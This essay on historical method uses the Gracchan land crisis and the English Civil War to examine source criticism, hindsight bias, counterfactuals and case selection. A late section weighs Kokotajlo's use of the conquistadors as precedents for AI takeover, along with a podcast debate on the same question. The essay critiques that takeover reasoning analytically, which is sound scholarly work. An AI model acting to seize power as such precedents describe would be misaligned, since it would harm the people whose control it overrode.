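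Political scientists call this kind of testing "process tracing". The historian dates each step, works out what the people involved knew and wanted, looks for the evidence the proposed mechanism should have left, and compares the episode with places where the supposed cause was missing.

### Reading the sources

Close study of an episode depends on handling the sources properly. In ACOUP's *What Do Historians Do?* (2025), Bret Devereaux divides the basic method into source criticism and historical reasoning. Source criticism means asking when, where and why someone produced a source, where that person got the information, and how the text reached us. Devereaux assumes that every source is biased and asks how the bias affects the source's usefulness. He begins his ancient history course with an Egyptian inscription that turns a debacle at Kadesh into a glorious victory, because students can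 learn about Egypt from the lie.

Reading sources correctly also takes specialist knowledge. In nineteenth-century British court records, the phrase "death recorded" almost always meant that the prisoner escaped execution. A writer who doesn't know this can mistake the phrase for a record of an execution and count hundreds of executions that never happened.

Devereaux describes historical reasoning as an argument to the best explanation, the one that fits the most evidence and needs the fewest unlikely assumptions. Historians may also use evidence from a similar society to fill a gap. For example, ancient writers mention elders who led towns in pre-Roman Spain but give few details of what they did. Devereaux uses the better-known councils of elders in Gaul, a related society nearby, to suggest some of their duties. He would drop the comparison if Spanish evidence contradicted it, and he leaves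 the question open where neither society provides an answer.

### The land crisis of 133 BC

Tiberius Gracchus's land law is a good subject for these methods because it seems to have had large consequences. According to ACOUP, surveys of the Republic usually present the careers and killings of Tiberius and his brother Gaius as the start of its collapse, if not quite the cause.

The traditional account of what led to the law comes mainly from Appian and Plutarch. Rome had taken a great deal of land from defeated enemies and kept much of it as public land, or *ager publicus*. Plutarch, in *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus*, explains that the state let poor citizens use some of it for a small rent, until the rich offered higher rents and drove them out. Modern historians combined this story with the effects of conscription, roughly as follows:

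1. Long wars overseas kept small farmers away for years, and their farms failed.
2. Rich Romans used the profits of conquest to take over the land, both public and private.
3. They worked it with slaves from the same wars, so the displaced farmers could not find work.
4. The landless poor raised fewer children, and Rome ran short of recruits, who had to own some property.
5. Tiberius saw what was happening and proposed to reclaim public land that anyone held above a legal limit and give it to the poor.

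Each step sounds plausible and leads naturally to the next, which may be why the account lasted so long. But the steps need different evidence, and some have held up much better than others.

### Could the farms survive without the soldiers?

If long service ruined farms, the trouble should have begun when campaigns became long. In *Rome at War*, Rosenstein (2004) looked for such a change in the second century BC and found none. The dates on which generals celebrated their triumphs suggest that armies were already staying together into early winter in the fourth and third centuries. Military service had therefore clashed with the autumn sowing for generations before Tiberius Gracchus. Rosenstein also found no evidence that commanders sent men home to tend their crops.

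He then used data on other farming societies to model how much labour a Roman household had and how much it needed. Most soldiers were unmarried young men, so a family was more likely to lose a son's labour than a father's. Older soldiers, who were more likely to be married, usually fought in the safer third line.

Rosenstein accepts that war did considerable harm. He estimates that at least 34 to 40% of the soldiers who served in the second century died in service. A reviewer of *Rome at War* found this estimate too low, because Rosenstein had added a whole new recruit for every man who died, though most of them would have served for a few years before dying. The corrected figure is about 37 to 44%.

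In Rosenstein's view, these deaths also left survivors with more land to share and better chances of marrying, so the population grew by 0.9 to 1.5% a year in the first half of the century. That seems too fast, since at 1.2% the population would double in under sixty years. *Demografía, esclavos y arrendatarios* (García Mac Gaw 2017) reports a more cautious estimate by the historian Luuk de Ligt. The war against Hannibal had killed a great many men but left most women alive, so the number of adult men could recover by about 0.8% a year while the adult population as a whole grew by only 0.4%.

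Rosenstein's model shows that typical households could have managed without their soldiers, but not that they did. A widow with small children may have lost her farm even if most of her neighbours coped. The evidence about dates is harder to dismiss. Roman farmers had already borne the burden of military service for two centuries, so it is a weak explanation for a crisis that began in the second century BC.

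### Did slave estates replace small farms?

Historians can estimate how much land large estates could have used profitably from the size of the market for their produce. *Public land in the Roman Republic* (Roselaar 2009) describes one such calculation, also by Rosenstein. A million townspeople would consume about 100 million litres of wine and 200 million kilograms of grain a year. If 300 senators and the 23,000 men of the next wealthiest class supplied all of it in equal shares, each would need only about 94 *iugera*, or 24 hectares. Many less wealthy landowners also sold food, which would make the average share even smaller.

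The number of slaves must have been smaller too. Earlier historians put the slave population of Italy under the first emperors at two or three million. Roman farming manuals suggest that one slave could look after about eight *iugera* of vines, and olives or grain required fewer slaves. Roselaar concludes from such figures that at most a few hundred thousand slaves produced basic foods in the second century.

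The estates also had a reason to keep small farmers nearby as extra workers for the harvest. Cato's manual includes a contract for the olive harvest that requires the contractor to supply fifty workers. An owner who kept fifty extra slaves for a few weeks' picking would have had to feed them all year.

Archaeology provides a more direct test. If slave-run villas replaced small farms, farms should have become rarer wherever villas multiplied. The archaeologist Alessandro Launaro compared surveys in which teams walked across ploughed fields and recorded the pottery and building rubble on the surface. According to *Marzano on De Hass and Tol, The Economic Integration of Roman Italy* (2018), Launaro found that farms increased in number alongside villas, with very few exceptions.

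In *Alessandro Launaro*, a review of the book that first set out this work, De Ligt (2012) accepts the general pattern but raises several problems. The book covers more than 5,000 sites, but some individual surveys found fewer than ten from the late Republic. A building of 600 square metres could count as a villa in one district and a medium-sized farm in another. Farms may also have become easier to find because more of their owners bought fine pottery.

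Dating is the most serious difficulty. Launaro's earlier pottery phase runs from 350 to 30 BC and the later one from 30 BC to AD 100, so a rise between them could have happened long after Tiberius died. In the Tiber Valley, more than 60% of all sites began in the first century AD. The surveys are therefore good evidence against the idea that slavery pushed Italy's small farmers into irreversible decline, but they can't show whether farmers near Rome were in trouble in the 130s BC.

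Excavation could date individual farms better, but archaeologists have usually preferred to dig villas and towns. In a review of *The Roman Peasant Project, 2009-2014* (2022), de Ligt reports that digs at eight sites in southern Tuscany almost doubled the number of excavated non-elite sites in Roman Italy.

### More people and fewer recruits

Appian and Plutarch both claim that the population was falling, and the census totals, which drifted down for about thirty years before Tiberius's law, seem to support them. In *Peasants, Citizens and Soldiers* (2012), De Ligt argues instead that the free population was growing, and that this growth itself caused the shortage of recruits by reducing the number of men who could serve.

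His argument concerns the years from 163 to 133 BC. Rome had settled tens of thousands of colonists in northern and southern Italy earlier in the century, but almost stopped doing so after 173. It also fought fewer large wars after 167, so more young men stayed at home and less plunder reached their families. When a father died, his sons divided the land. A man probably needed four or five *iugera* to qualify for the legions. If a farmer with twelve *iugera* left them equally to three sons, each would get four. If the threshold was five, none of them would qualify, although their father had.

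This mechanism explains the rural poverty and the recruiters' worries without assuming that the poor stopped having children. De Ligt points out that poor people in other preindustrial societies did not generally do so. *Peasants, Citizens and Soldiers* adds that landless men found it hard to become tenants partly because the army could conscript free tenants, which made them less reliable workers for landlords.

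Some historians dislike the new emphasis on population. *Political conflict, demography and mode of production in Ancient Rome* argues that recent accounts treat population as if it simply outgrew the available resources, when its effects depend on how a society organises production. This criticism is fair to cruder accounts, but de Ligt's already depends on inheritance, recruitment rules and landlords' behaviour. A bigger problem is the shortage of direct evidence. No set of wills or farm sizes survives from the 140s, and García Mac Gaw warns that the whole subject relies heavily on assumptions and conditional statements.

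### What Tiberius could have known

Tiberius had good reasons to believe that the free population was shrinking. The census was the state's only means of counting it, and the totals were falling. But the census of 125/4 BC, eight years after his death, recorded about 75,000 more citizens than the one six years earlier, an increase far too large to come from births. Earlier censuses had probably missed men who were avoiding service in Spain, where the wars were dangerous and brought little plunder. De Ligt thinks that Tiberius's land grants and a lower property qualification also raised the total. Gaius knew the new figure when he became tribune, and Roselaar suggests that this is why he made land less central to his programme.

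Gaius also described how his brother got the idea. On his way to the war at Numantia, in Spain, Tiberius travelled through Etruria and saw few free people but many foreign slaves working the fields and tending the flocks. Roselaar notes that coastal Etruria was one of the districts where estates were concentrated. Tiberius would also have known Latium and Campania, where large estates were spreading too, but he had probably seen little of the regions where small farmers were doing better.

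Historians have often criticised Appian and Plutarch for repeating Gracchan propaganda. Roselaar points out that if the two writers drew on what the brothers wrote and said, their accounts are valuable evidence of how the brothers understood the problem, even where they are wrong about Italy. She also notices that Appian's introduction uses the Greek imperfect tense, which suggests repeated action. He seems to have been summarising how Rome treated conquered land over several centuries, so historians should not assume that everything in the passage happened just before 133.

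Much of the older account survives this scrutiny, including the poverty, landlessness and slave estates it describes. Moving goods by land was expensive, so men who grew food for Rome wanted land close to the city. Most Roman citizens also lived there, and their growing population was dividing its farms into smaller plots. Roselaar thinks that many small farmers in the area sold their land, though most of it was private and they may have got a decent price for it. They then looked for work in Rome, where public building declined after about 140 BC. Three claims have held up badly: that long military service was the main cause, that the whole of Italy was affected, and that the free population was already falling.

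The free rural population may have fallen later. In De Ligt's own model, it was about 11% smaller in 28 BC than in 225 BC, compared with about 30% in the older version. Much of this decline reflects the growth of Rome and the settlement of veterans overseas.

Tiberius's mistaken diagnosis also had consequences. Because he blamed the occupation of public land, he set out to redistribute it, and Italian allies were farming much of it. Roselaar counts the allies' loss of this land among the causes of the war they began in 91 BC. Even with perfect population figures, a historian who ignored what Tiberius believed would have trouble explaining why Rome came into conflict with its allies.

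### Rising gentry, falling peers

English historians had a similar argument about the Civil War, with much better sources. In 1941 the economic historian R. H. Tawney argued that the gentry, landowners who ranked below the peerage, had gained land in the century before the war while the Crown and many old noble families lost it. He thought political power had not kept up with this change in wealth, and that the war was part of the adjustment. He supported this by counting who owned manors, the traditional units of landed property.

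Lawrence Stone added in 1948 that the Elizabethan nobility had been close to ruin, based on the enormous debts he found in legal bonds that peers had signed. His former tutor Hugh Trevor-Roper replied that Stone had misread the bonds. The sum in a bond was commonly the penalty for default, about twice the loan, and some bonds did not involve a loan at all. As with "death recorded", the mistake came from not knowing how the clerks used the form.

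Trevor-Roper argued that many of the gentry were getting poorer, and that these men had provided much of the opposition to the king. Historians were now using opposite trends to explain the same war. J. P. Cooper then pointed out that manors varied so much in size and value that counting them could not show who was getting richer.

Stone later offered a more careful explanation in *The Causes of the English Revolution* (1972), separating the long-term preconditions of 1529–1629 from the precipitants of the 1630s and the triggers of 1640–42. In his structural-demographic account of the war, published in 1991, Goldstone argued that population growth set landowning families competing with one another. England's population had grown from about 2.8 million in 1541 to about 5.1 million in 1641. Some families rose while others fell in his account, which did not depend on one class displacing another.

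If the English Civil War was a struggle between a rising gentry and a declining nobility, there should have been some social or economic difference between the two sides. In 1954 Douglas Brunton and Donald Pennington published a study of the members of the Long Parliament, which first met in November 1640 and later fought the king. The royalist and parliamentarian members came from much the same kinds of families and had similar economic interests. The clearest difference was that the royalists were, on average, about ten years younger.

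This is strong evidence against Tawney's explanation, at least for the men who led the two sides, but much weaker evidence against Goldstone's. If elite families were competing with one another for land and office, there is no reason to expect rich gentry on one side and poor peers on the other.

We have to test Goldstone's account differently, by looking at what the king's opponents wanted. In 1641 Charles gave some of them jobs, making Oliver St John solicitor-general and Viscount Saye and Sele master of a lucrative royal court. Both still sided with Parliament in 1642, so frustrated ambition can't have been their only motive. But we can't infer much from these two cases about the thousands of lesser gentlemen who never got such an offer.

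### Three kingdoms, 1637–1642

Conrad Russell, the most influential of the historians who returned to political events, thought the social explanations had begun in the wrong place. Charles I also ruled Scotland and Ireland, and both rebelled before England did. A theory about English landownership could not explain why they rebelled first.

In 1637 Charles imposed a new prayer book on Scotland without consulting its parliament or church assembly. Many Scots thought the book was close to Catholicism. They rioted in Edinburgh that July and in 1638 signed a National Covenant to defend their church. Charles decided to fight them. He called an English parliament in April 1640 to pay for the war, but its members wanted to discuss their grievances first, and he dissolved it after three weeks. In August a Scottish army crossed the border, beat the English at Newburn and occupied the north-east.

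Because of the defeat, Charles had agreed to pay the Scottish army £850 a day until the two sides made peace, and only a parliament could raise that much. He therefore could not dissolve the Long Parliament as he had dissolved the one before it. In May 1641 he accepted a law that prevented him from doing so without its consent.

There was still no civil war because, as Russell stressed, a civil war needs two sides, and hardly anyone would have fought for the king. A royalist party formed during 1641, largely because some members of Parliament feared that their colleagues meant to abolish bishops and go on making demands. In October Catholics in Ireland rebelled, and England needed an army to send against them, but the king's opponents did not trust him to command it. In November the Commons passed a long list of complaints about his reign by only 159 votes to 148. Charles tried to arrest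 five members of the Commons in January 1642, failed, and left London. By August he was at war with Parliament.

In *The Causes of the English Civil War* (1990), Russell listed seven developments that together produced the war, including the wars with Scotland, England's defeat, the failure to reach a settlement, Parliament's survival and the formation of two sides. Each had its own causes, so a single trend such as the rise of the gentry was unlikely to explain them all. For example, a weakening monarchy might explain why Charles lost to the Scots, but it makes it harder to understand why so many landowners rallied to him a year later.

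Tax records support the view that the crisis began late. From 1635 Charles collected ship money, a levy for the navy, from the whole of England without Parliament's approval. His officials received over nine-tenths of what he demanded in the first few years, but only about a fifth of the 1639 levy, after the trouble with Scotland had started. Landowners probably would not have paid so reliably in the early years if they had been in open revolt against royal power for a generation.

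People could pay a tax without accepting it, though, and the tax accounts alone don't show why they paid or what they thought. A man who refused could lose his goods, and his neighbours might have to make up the difference. Sir Roger Twysden, a Kentish landowner, recorded how local gentlemen argued over the judges' support for ship money in 1637. Some of them thought it threatened the law and their property. Richard Cust found that handwritten newsletters had been spreading stories of conflict between king and Parliament since the 1620s.

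### Why was the state so weak?

Russell's opponents reasonably replied that a stronger state would have survived the crisis, even if Scottish rebels and a disputed prayer book started it. Tudor monarchs had fought the Scots repeatedly without losing control of England. The comparison is imperfect, because some English landowners sympathised with the Scots in 1640, whereas few had done so in the earlier wars. Still, a historian who explains only the trigger does not explain why Charles could not pay for a few months of fighting.

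Part of the answer is a long-run trend. Prices had risen several-fold since 1500, and war had become more expensive. Yet the yield of the subsidy, Parliament's main direct tax, had fallen from roughly £140,000 early in Elizabeth's reign to about £55,000 in 1628, partly because local gentlemen assessed one another's wealth and kept the valuations low.

This mechanism makes the weakness look more political than Goldstone's theory suggests. From 1643 Parliament imposed an excise, a tax on goods such as beer, along with heavy direct taxes, and raised far more than Charles ever had. Apart from the damage done by the war, the population and its wealth had hardly changed in three years. The country could evidently support a much stronger state, but Charles lacked the consent and the administration to create one. Parliament built that administration under the pressure of war, and often used soldiers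 to help collect the money.

Russell accepted that there were long-term causes, and in his 1990 book he names three: the difficulty of ruling several kingdoms, religious division, and a financial system that could not cope with inflation and the rising cost of war. The last of these overlaps a good deal with Stone's and Goldstone's explanations. Russell objected mainly to the idea that social change had created two opposing classes that were bound to fight.

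Later historians mostly combined the two approaches. In her 1991 book on the causes of the war, Ann Hughes accepted that events in Scotland and Ireland were essential but argued that English people had serious political disagreements well before 1637. Historians still share the social historians' interest in royal finance, the growth of London and the wider public that followed politics, but few now explain the war by the rise of the gentry or leave out Scotland and Ireland.

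Some historians also look for social causes on a smaller scale. In 1985 David Underdown compared communities in Somerset, Dorset and Wiltshire and found more support for Parliament in areas of dairy farming and clothmaking, and more for the king in the grain-growing villages of the chalk downs. John Morrill and others doubted that the surviving evidence of ordinary people's loyalties was good enough to support this finding. But Underdown's method addresses a weakness in the older studies, because he compared places where his supposed cause was present with nearby places where it was absent.

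### From one case to many

Tawney offered an explanation of one war, so evidence from that war could refute it. A single case can also refute a broader claim if the claim allows no exceptions. For example, England in 1642 counts against the claim that old monarchies collapse only when a new class has overtaken the old one. Another claim is that population growth, high food prices and expensive wars always produce a revolt. England had all three in the 1590s, along with four bad harvests in a row, but the nearest thing to a popular rising was a plot in Oxfordshire that attracted a handful of men.

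Most modern theories claim only that some condition makes breakdown more likely, and one case is weak evidence about such a claim. Suppose that, over a generation, 5% of ordinary states break down, and that a theory says population pressure raises the figure to 20%. A state under pressure then has an 80% chance of surviving if the theory is right, and a 95% chance if pressure makes no difference. A historian who began with even odds on the theory, and then found one such state that survived, should lower the theory's probability to about 46%. Ten independent cases of survival, and no breakdowns, would reduce it to about 15%. So testing the theory takes many cases, however carefully someone has studied the first.

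Trivellato discusses the microhistorian Edoardo Grendi's phrase "the exceptional normal", by which he meant that an unusual document can reveal something ordinary if a historian reads it closely. The trial of a strange miller, for example, may record ideas that many people held but had no reason to write down. Giovanni Levi has since argued that historians should ask the same questions in different places without assuming that the answers will be the same. His work on Piedmont shows that kinship also affected the price of land there, which disproves the idea that supply and demand alone set it everywhere. Finding out how often kinship mattered would require asking the same question in other villages.

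*Explaining large historical change* recommends this kind of comparison because a single name, such as "European fascism", usually covers processes that differed from place to place. Several case studies can show which features the places shared and which appeared in only one. The slaves and empty fields that Tiberius Gracchus saw when he rode through Etruria were probably real, but without such studies he could not know how much of Italy looked the same.

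## How well-studied episodes mislead

Tiberius Gracchus misjudged Italy partly because he had seen so little of it. Modern historians of the Gracchi have much better evidence, but they know that the Republic fell, which can make it harder for them to judge what was likely in 133 BC.

### Knowing the outcome

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of such knowledge in 1975. He gave students about 150 words on a war they were unlikely to have heard of (Fischhoff 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper). In November 1814 the British began a campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding the frontier of Bengal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and all but one of the British commanders suffered minor defeats.

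Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the passage. The British had won, so three of the groups had read a false ending.

| Ending | Average estimate by readers who did not know the ending | Average estimate by readers who believed this ending had happened |
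|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each group had only twenty students, but Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four different stories. All 24 endings seemed more likely to readers who believed they had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

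Readers' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought were important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Readers who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale of importance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Historians make the same kind of judgment whenever they decide what to put in a book. Fischhoff quotes R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable "by dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed", a complaint his critics could have made about his own much later work on the rising gentry.

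Some of the shift might be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about what was likely. If the Gurkhas had won two of four similar wars and then won a fifth, their record would improve from 50% to 60%. So Fischhoff ran a second experiment, asking readers to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. On average, they still rated the ending they had been given 9.2 points higher than readers who didn't know it, which is hard to defend as learning. The Gurkha story gave weaker results this time. Readers who knew of the British victory put its probability at 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% that uninformed readers gave. Fischhoff attributes this to sampling error, which is plausible with such small groups, though small groups can also exaggerate an effect.

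FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to replicate the paper. One, which repeated the second experiment with 890 people, succeeded, and the other two failed. Psychologists have also looked for hindsight bias with many other materials, and Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies in 2004 and found a modest average effect. So the bias is probably real, but these results don't justify using 10.8 points as a standard correction.

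Hindsight can make the past seem unsurprising, which makes a theory of history too easy to confirm. Conrad Russell avoided this by asking why England had no civil war in 1641, a question that historians have no reason to ask if they think the war was coming anyway.

Russell's question is an example of reading history forward. *Reading History Forward* describes the opposite habit, in which historians who know the outcome select evidence one-sidedly. They can resist it by relying first on documents that people wrote before the outcome, and by listing the results those people hoped for or feared. Plenty of letters and diaries exist for 1641, but Plutarch and Appian wrote about Tiberius more than two centuries after his death and knew the outcome.

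Another remedy is to write down one's expectations before reading further. *Predictions questions about conquistadors* does this for the Spanish conquests in the Americas. It predicted that guns had not mattered much to Hernán Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs. It also ranked steel armour first in importance, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but gave only a 20% chance that this exact order would hold up. Such a record makes it harder to believe later that one knew the answer all along, but it cannot remove the larger effect of hindsight, because everyone already knows that Cortés won.

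### Imagining other outcomes

Historians can also try to counter hindsight by imagining in detail how events might have gone differently. This can help, but it can also make the alternatives seem more likely than they were.

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2017, first published in 2001), Tetlock and Lebow studied professional observers of world politics. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Their reaction looks a lot like hindsight bias backed by a theory.

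The two political scientists then tried to weaken these convictions. In one experiment they asked experts how likely a violent ending had been at each stage of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. Some of the experts first divided the violent endings into kinds, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean and fighting that spread, or wars with and without nuclear weapons. These experts judged a violent ending more likely than the others did, and thought it had remained possible for longer.

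People tend to give a category a larger share when they judge its parts separately, an effect psychologists call "unpacking". In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students to estimate what share of deaths in the United States came from natural causes. One group said 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and its estimates added up to 73%.

Part of the increase may be an improvement, because "a more violent ending" is vague and naming the possibilities can remind an expert of one they had forgotten. But people also tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it, and a specific story is easier to picture than a category. Adding detail to a story can't make it more likely, so a nuclear war that starts with a submarine can't be more likely than a nuclear war with any cause.

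Hindsight probably works in a similar way. Someone who knows the outcome can easily picture the path that led to it, while the alternatives remain vague. Unpacking the alternatives makes them more detailed, so it shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. We have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Tetlock and Lebow warn that the more effort experts put into exploring alternative worlds, the more likely they are to assign too much probability to too many of them.

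Adding up the probabilities is a simple check for consistency. Suppose a historian thinks that in January 1642 England had a 70% chance of civil war and a 30% chance of avoiding it. The historian then estimates the chances of four ways to avoid it: Charles gives up command of the army for Ireland (15%), the moderates in Parliament make a deal with him (15%), he goes abroad and no royalist army forms (10%), or the two sides settle in some other way (10%). These add up to 50%, and with the 70% for war the total is 120%.

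Scaling the estimates down to total 100% would raise the chance of peace to about 42%, but this favors peace because the historian divided only the peaceful outcomes into parts. War could also have started in several ways, and listing them would raise the estimate for war. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both about what happened and about what didn't, then weighing the conflicting answers against each other. If the answers differ widely, a range such as 30 to 45% would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure.

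Some historians prefer to avoid counterfactuals. In a master class for Edge (2015), Tetlock described E. H. Carr, who thought of them as a parlour game, and the economic historian Robert Fogel, who thought that claims about causes depend on them. Fogel seems right. Anyone who says that Charles's Scottish war brought on the English crisis implies that without the war the crisis would have come later, or differently, or not at all. Historians who refuse to discuss those alternatives leave the causal claim unexamined.

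Sometimes there is also evidence beyond imagination for what would have happened otherwise. In *On the wisdom of the historians*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith criticises historians who argue that American slavery was crucial to the Industrial Revolution but won't ask whether industry would have grown without it. He mentions research which found that British regions with more ties to the overseas slave economy industrialised slightly faster in the early 1800s, an effect estimated to have raised Britain's total output by about 3.5%. Smith stresses that economic historians are still arguing about this, but a dispute over a percentage is easier to settle than one over whether slavery was "crucial".

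### Which episodes, and whose account?

Historians can study only what left records, and they prefer episodes in which a lot happened. Bret Devereaux, in *New Acquisitions* (2022), discusses a map of all known battles on which Europe is crowded and the Mongolian steppe looks peaceful. The steppe was very violent in the short periods for which evidence survives, but its people wrote almost nothing down. The Americas before 1492 have the same problem. Such a map mostly shows where people kept records, so anyone who picks battles from it will learn how literate societies fought.

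The same thing happens within a single archive. Court records preserve quarrels, so a village that historians know through its lawsuits will probably look more quarrelsome than it was.

Choosing episodes for their drama creates a separate problem, because drama usually depends on the outcome. Suppose food prices rose sharply before nine out of ten famous revolutions, but also in 90 out of 100 similar periods without a revolution. The price rises would not help to distinguish the periods that ended in revolution from those that didn't. A historian who studied only the ten revolutions might never discover this, however carefully they examined each one. The remedy is to choose cases by the supposed cause, before looking at what followed. A study of hunger and revolt that includes England in the 1640s should also include the 1590s, when food was expensive and almost nobody rebelled.

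Social scientists who use history have to choose historians as well as episodes. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, points out that they usually take their facts from historians' books, which disagree with one another and rest on theories. Readers who already hold a theory tend to find the books that support it more convincing. In 1960, for example, someone who believed that rising classes cause revolutions could have taken the English case from Tawney, and someone who believed that declining classes cause them could have taken it from Trevor-Roper. Both would have had properly sourced evidence, but it would not have been much of a test of their theories.

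The sociologist John Goldthorpe complained in 1991 that historical sociologists were free to "pick-and-mix" from historians' accounts. Lustick's answer was to study historians' disagreements by asking who reached which conclusions and why. *The Problem of History* (Møller 2022) adds that many common beliefs about the past rest on outdated research or on stories written down long after the event. *The Problem of History Revisited* gives the example of feudalism. Scholars once thought ancient China had a feudalism much like medieval Europe's. They later decided that China hadn't been feudal, and then that Europe hadn't been either, though some now accept the word for Europe if it is carefully defined. Whether a database codes a society as "feudal" could therefore depend on when the coder's sources were written.

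Jørgen Møller proposes five rules for social scientists. They should take their facts from historians and archaeologists rather than from other social scientists, prefer recent work, check that a historian's definition of a term matches their own, use narrow concepts where possible, and cite page numbers so that others can check. *The Ulysses Principle* (Møller and Skaaning 2021) compares such rules to Ulysses tying himself to the mast, since they limit the researcher's choices in advance.

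The rules make biased selection harder to hide, but they can't prevent it. A work's recency is an imperfect guide to its quality, because historians follow fashions and a new book may be provocative rather than right. Møller admits that he finds his own advice hard to follow, partly because journals reward clear findings. Where historians disagree on something important, it would be safer to run the analysis once for each main account. For example, a test of whether population pressure weakened the Roman Republic could be run once with Luuk de Ligt's account, in which the population grew, and again with the older accounts, in which it shrank. If the conclusion changes, the study should report that it depends on which account is used.

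### Arguing from one past case

Most people who use history to think about the present compare it with a single episode. Devereaux sets out the form of the argument, which is roughly this:

1. A past situation led to a certain result.
2. The present situation is like the past one.
3. So the present situation may lead to the same result.

The first step fails if something else caused the result. The second fails if the two situations are alike only in ways that did not affect the result. Even if both steps hold, the conclusion is only that the second situation may turn out the same way, and similar situations might usually have turned out differently.

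Devereaux and Smith argued about this in August 2022, after Devereaux wrote a short article comparing the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 with attempts to seize power in ancient Greek cities. One lesson he drew was that "Would-be tyrants keep trying until they succeed." Smith replied that this is a predictive theory, whatever historians call it, and that theories need tests. He raised Richard Nixon, who resigned, and the dictators who gave up power as possible counterexamples. He suggested searching the historical record for characteristics that would have shown in advance who would keep trying and who would give up. He thinks readers should treat historians' lessons as punditry unless they pass some test of this kind.

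Devereaux answered that Smith had left out his caveats. He had warned in the article about the risks of comparing such distant cultures, and had put "data set" in quotation marks. Nixon was a poor counterexample, because Greek tyrants took power outside the constitution and used violence, whereas he won elections and left office when Congress was about to remove him. Devereaux also doubted that Smith's test would work, since the researcher would have to represent men like Caesar and Napoleon as numbers. As an example of what can go wrong, he cited an influential study of whether democracies fight each other, which counts the United States of 1812 as a democracy, despite slavery, but not Britain, where an elected parliament held most of the power.

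Devereaux is right about Nixon and about the drawbacks of coding, but Smith has the stronger case on the main point. Devereaux says that historians point out possibilities and don't estimate probabilities, because there are too many unknown factors. But almost anything is possible, so when he says that past tyrants' persistence makes "some concern" about present ones reasonable, he must think the chance is more than tiny, which is a rough estimate of probability.

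A crude test of the lesson that failed would-be tyrants try again wouldn't need a regression. Devereaux mentions two Athenians, Peisistratos and Cylon. Peisistratos seized power, lost it twice and came back each time. Cylon tried once in the seventh century BC and failed, and there is no record of a second attempt. So the lesson needs at least the qualifier "sometimes", which Devereaux says editors tend to cut from short articles. A longer list of would-be tyrants would help to show how often they tried again, but it would be biased because Greek writers had more to say about the men who eventually won.

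A reader who commented on Devereaux's essay suggested a more modest use for single cases: refuting claims that something is impossible or inevitable. People who cite a precedent often show that something is possible and then suggest that it is likely.

### Cortés as a precedent for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, used three conquests in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to answer people who thought that nobody could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined, or growing much faster than everyone else for a while. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Europeans when he set out to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean for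 Portugal.

Kokotajlo says that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. After reading more history, he gave a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, and said his overall opinion had not changed.

The conquests refute the claim that a conqueror needs more power than everyone else, at least for regions. They are much weaker evidence about how often small forces win, because a study that starts from famous conquerors will leave out the expeditions that failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto took about 600 men through the American south-east from 1539, lost roughly half and founded no colony.

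The causes of these successes are also unclear. Smallpox killed a great many people in Mexico during the war. Kokotajlo replies to this objection that disease did nothing for Afonso, but Afonso took ports rather than an inland empire, so his case can't show that Cortés would have won without smallpox. Afonso's success was also slightly less complete than *Precedents for Takeover* suggests. It dates the success of his plan to 1513, but his attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed that year. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, who made up nearly all of his army. A historian could describe the fall of the Aztecs as a revolt by their enemies with Spanish help, which would make it a precedent for a different kind of event.

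In a 2025 podcast, Dwarkesh Patel put the case for worrying to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of a company that aims to automate all work. Patel cited Cortés and the East India Company, the British trading firm that came to rule much of India. Erdil cited powerful states that leave weak neighbours alone. Besiroglu preferred the example of the Industrial Revolution. He said that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling that period a "horsepower explosion", because farming, transport, law and finance were changing too.

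Choosing one of these precedents largely determines the conclusion. Someone who starts from Cortés will ask how people could defend themselves, while someone who starts from peaceful neighbours will ask what makes trade more attractive than conquest. We can't tell from the facts about Mexico which comparison fits, because that depends on what AI systems will want, how far they will depend on people and whether laws will bind them. The two sides already disagree about those questions. A forecaster could look for a larger reference class, but would still have to decide which cases belong in it.

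The East India Company's history can support either side, depending on where one ends it. The Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to ask the emperor's pardon in 1690. For decades after that it mostly traded. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal, and by 1765 it was collecting the province's taxes. In the meantime the Mughal Empire had broken up into rival states, and the Company had recruited Indian soldiers and found allies among the Bengali ruler's own commanders and bankers. Anyone who uses the Company as a warning about AI should say which of these conditions they expect to recur.

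## Whether accidents and individuals change the large outcome

Robert Clive commanded the East India Company's army in Bengal in 1757. If any competent officer would have done much the same, a historian can explain British rule in India without knowing much about Clive. If not, even a very good account of the Mughal Empire's decline will leave out an essential part of the explanation. The value of studying particular people and accidents therefore depends partly on whether small causes cancel out in the long run.

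### When small causes cancel

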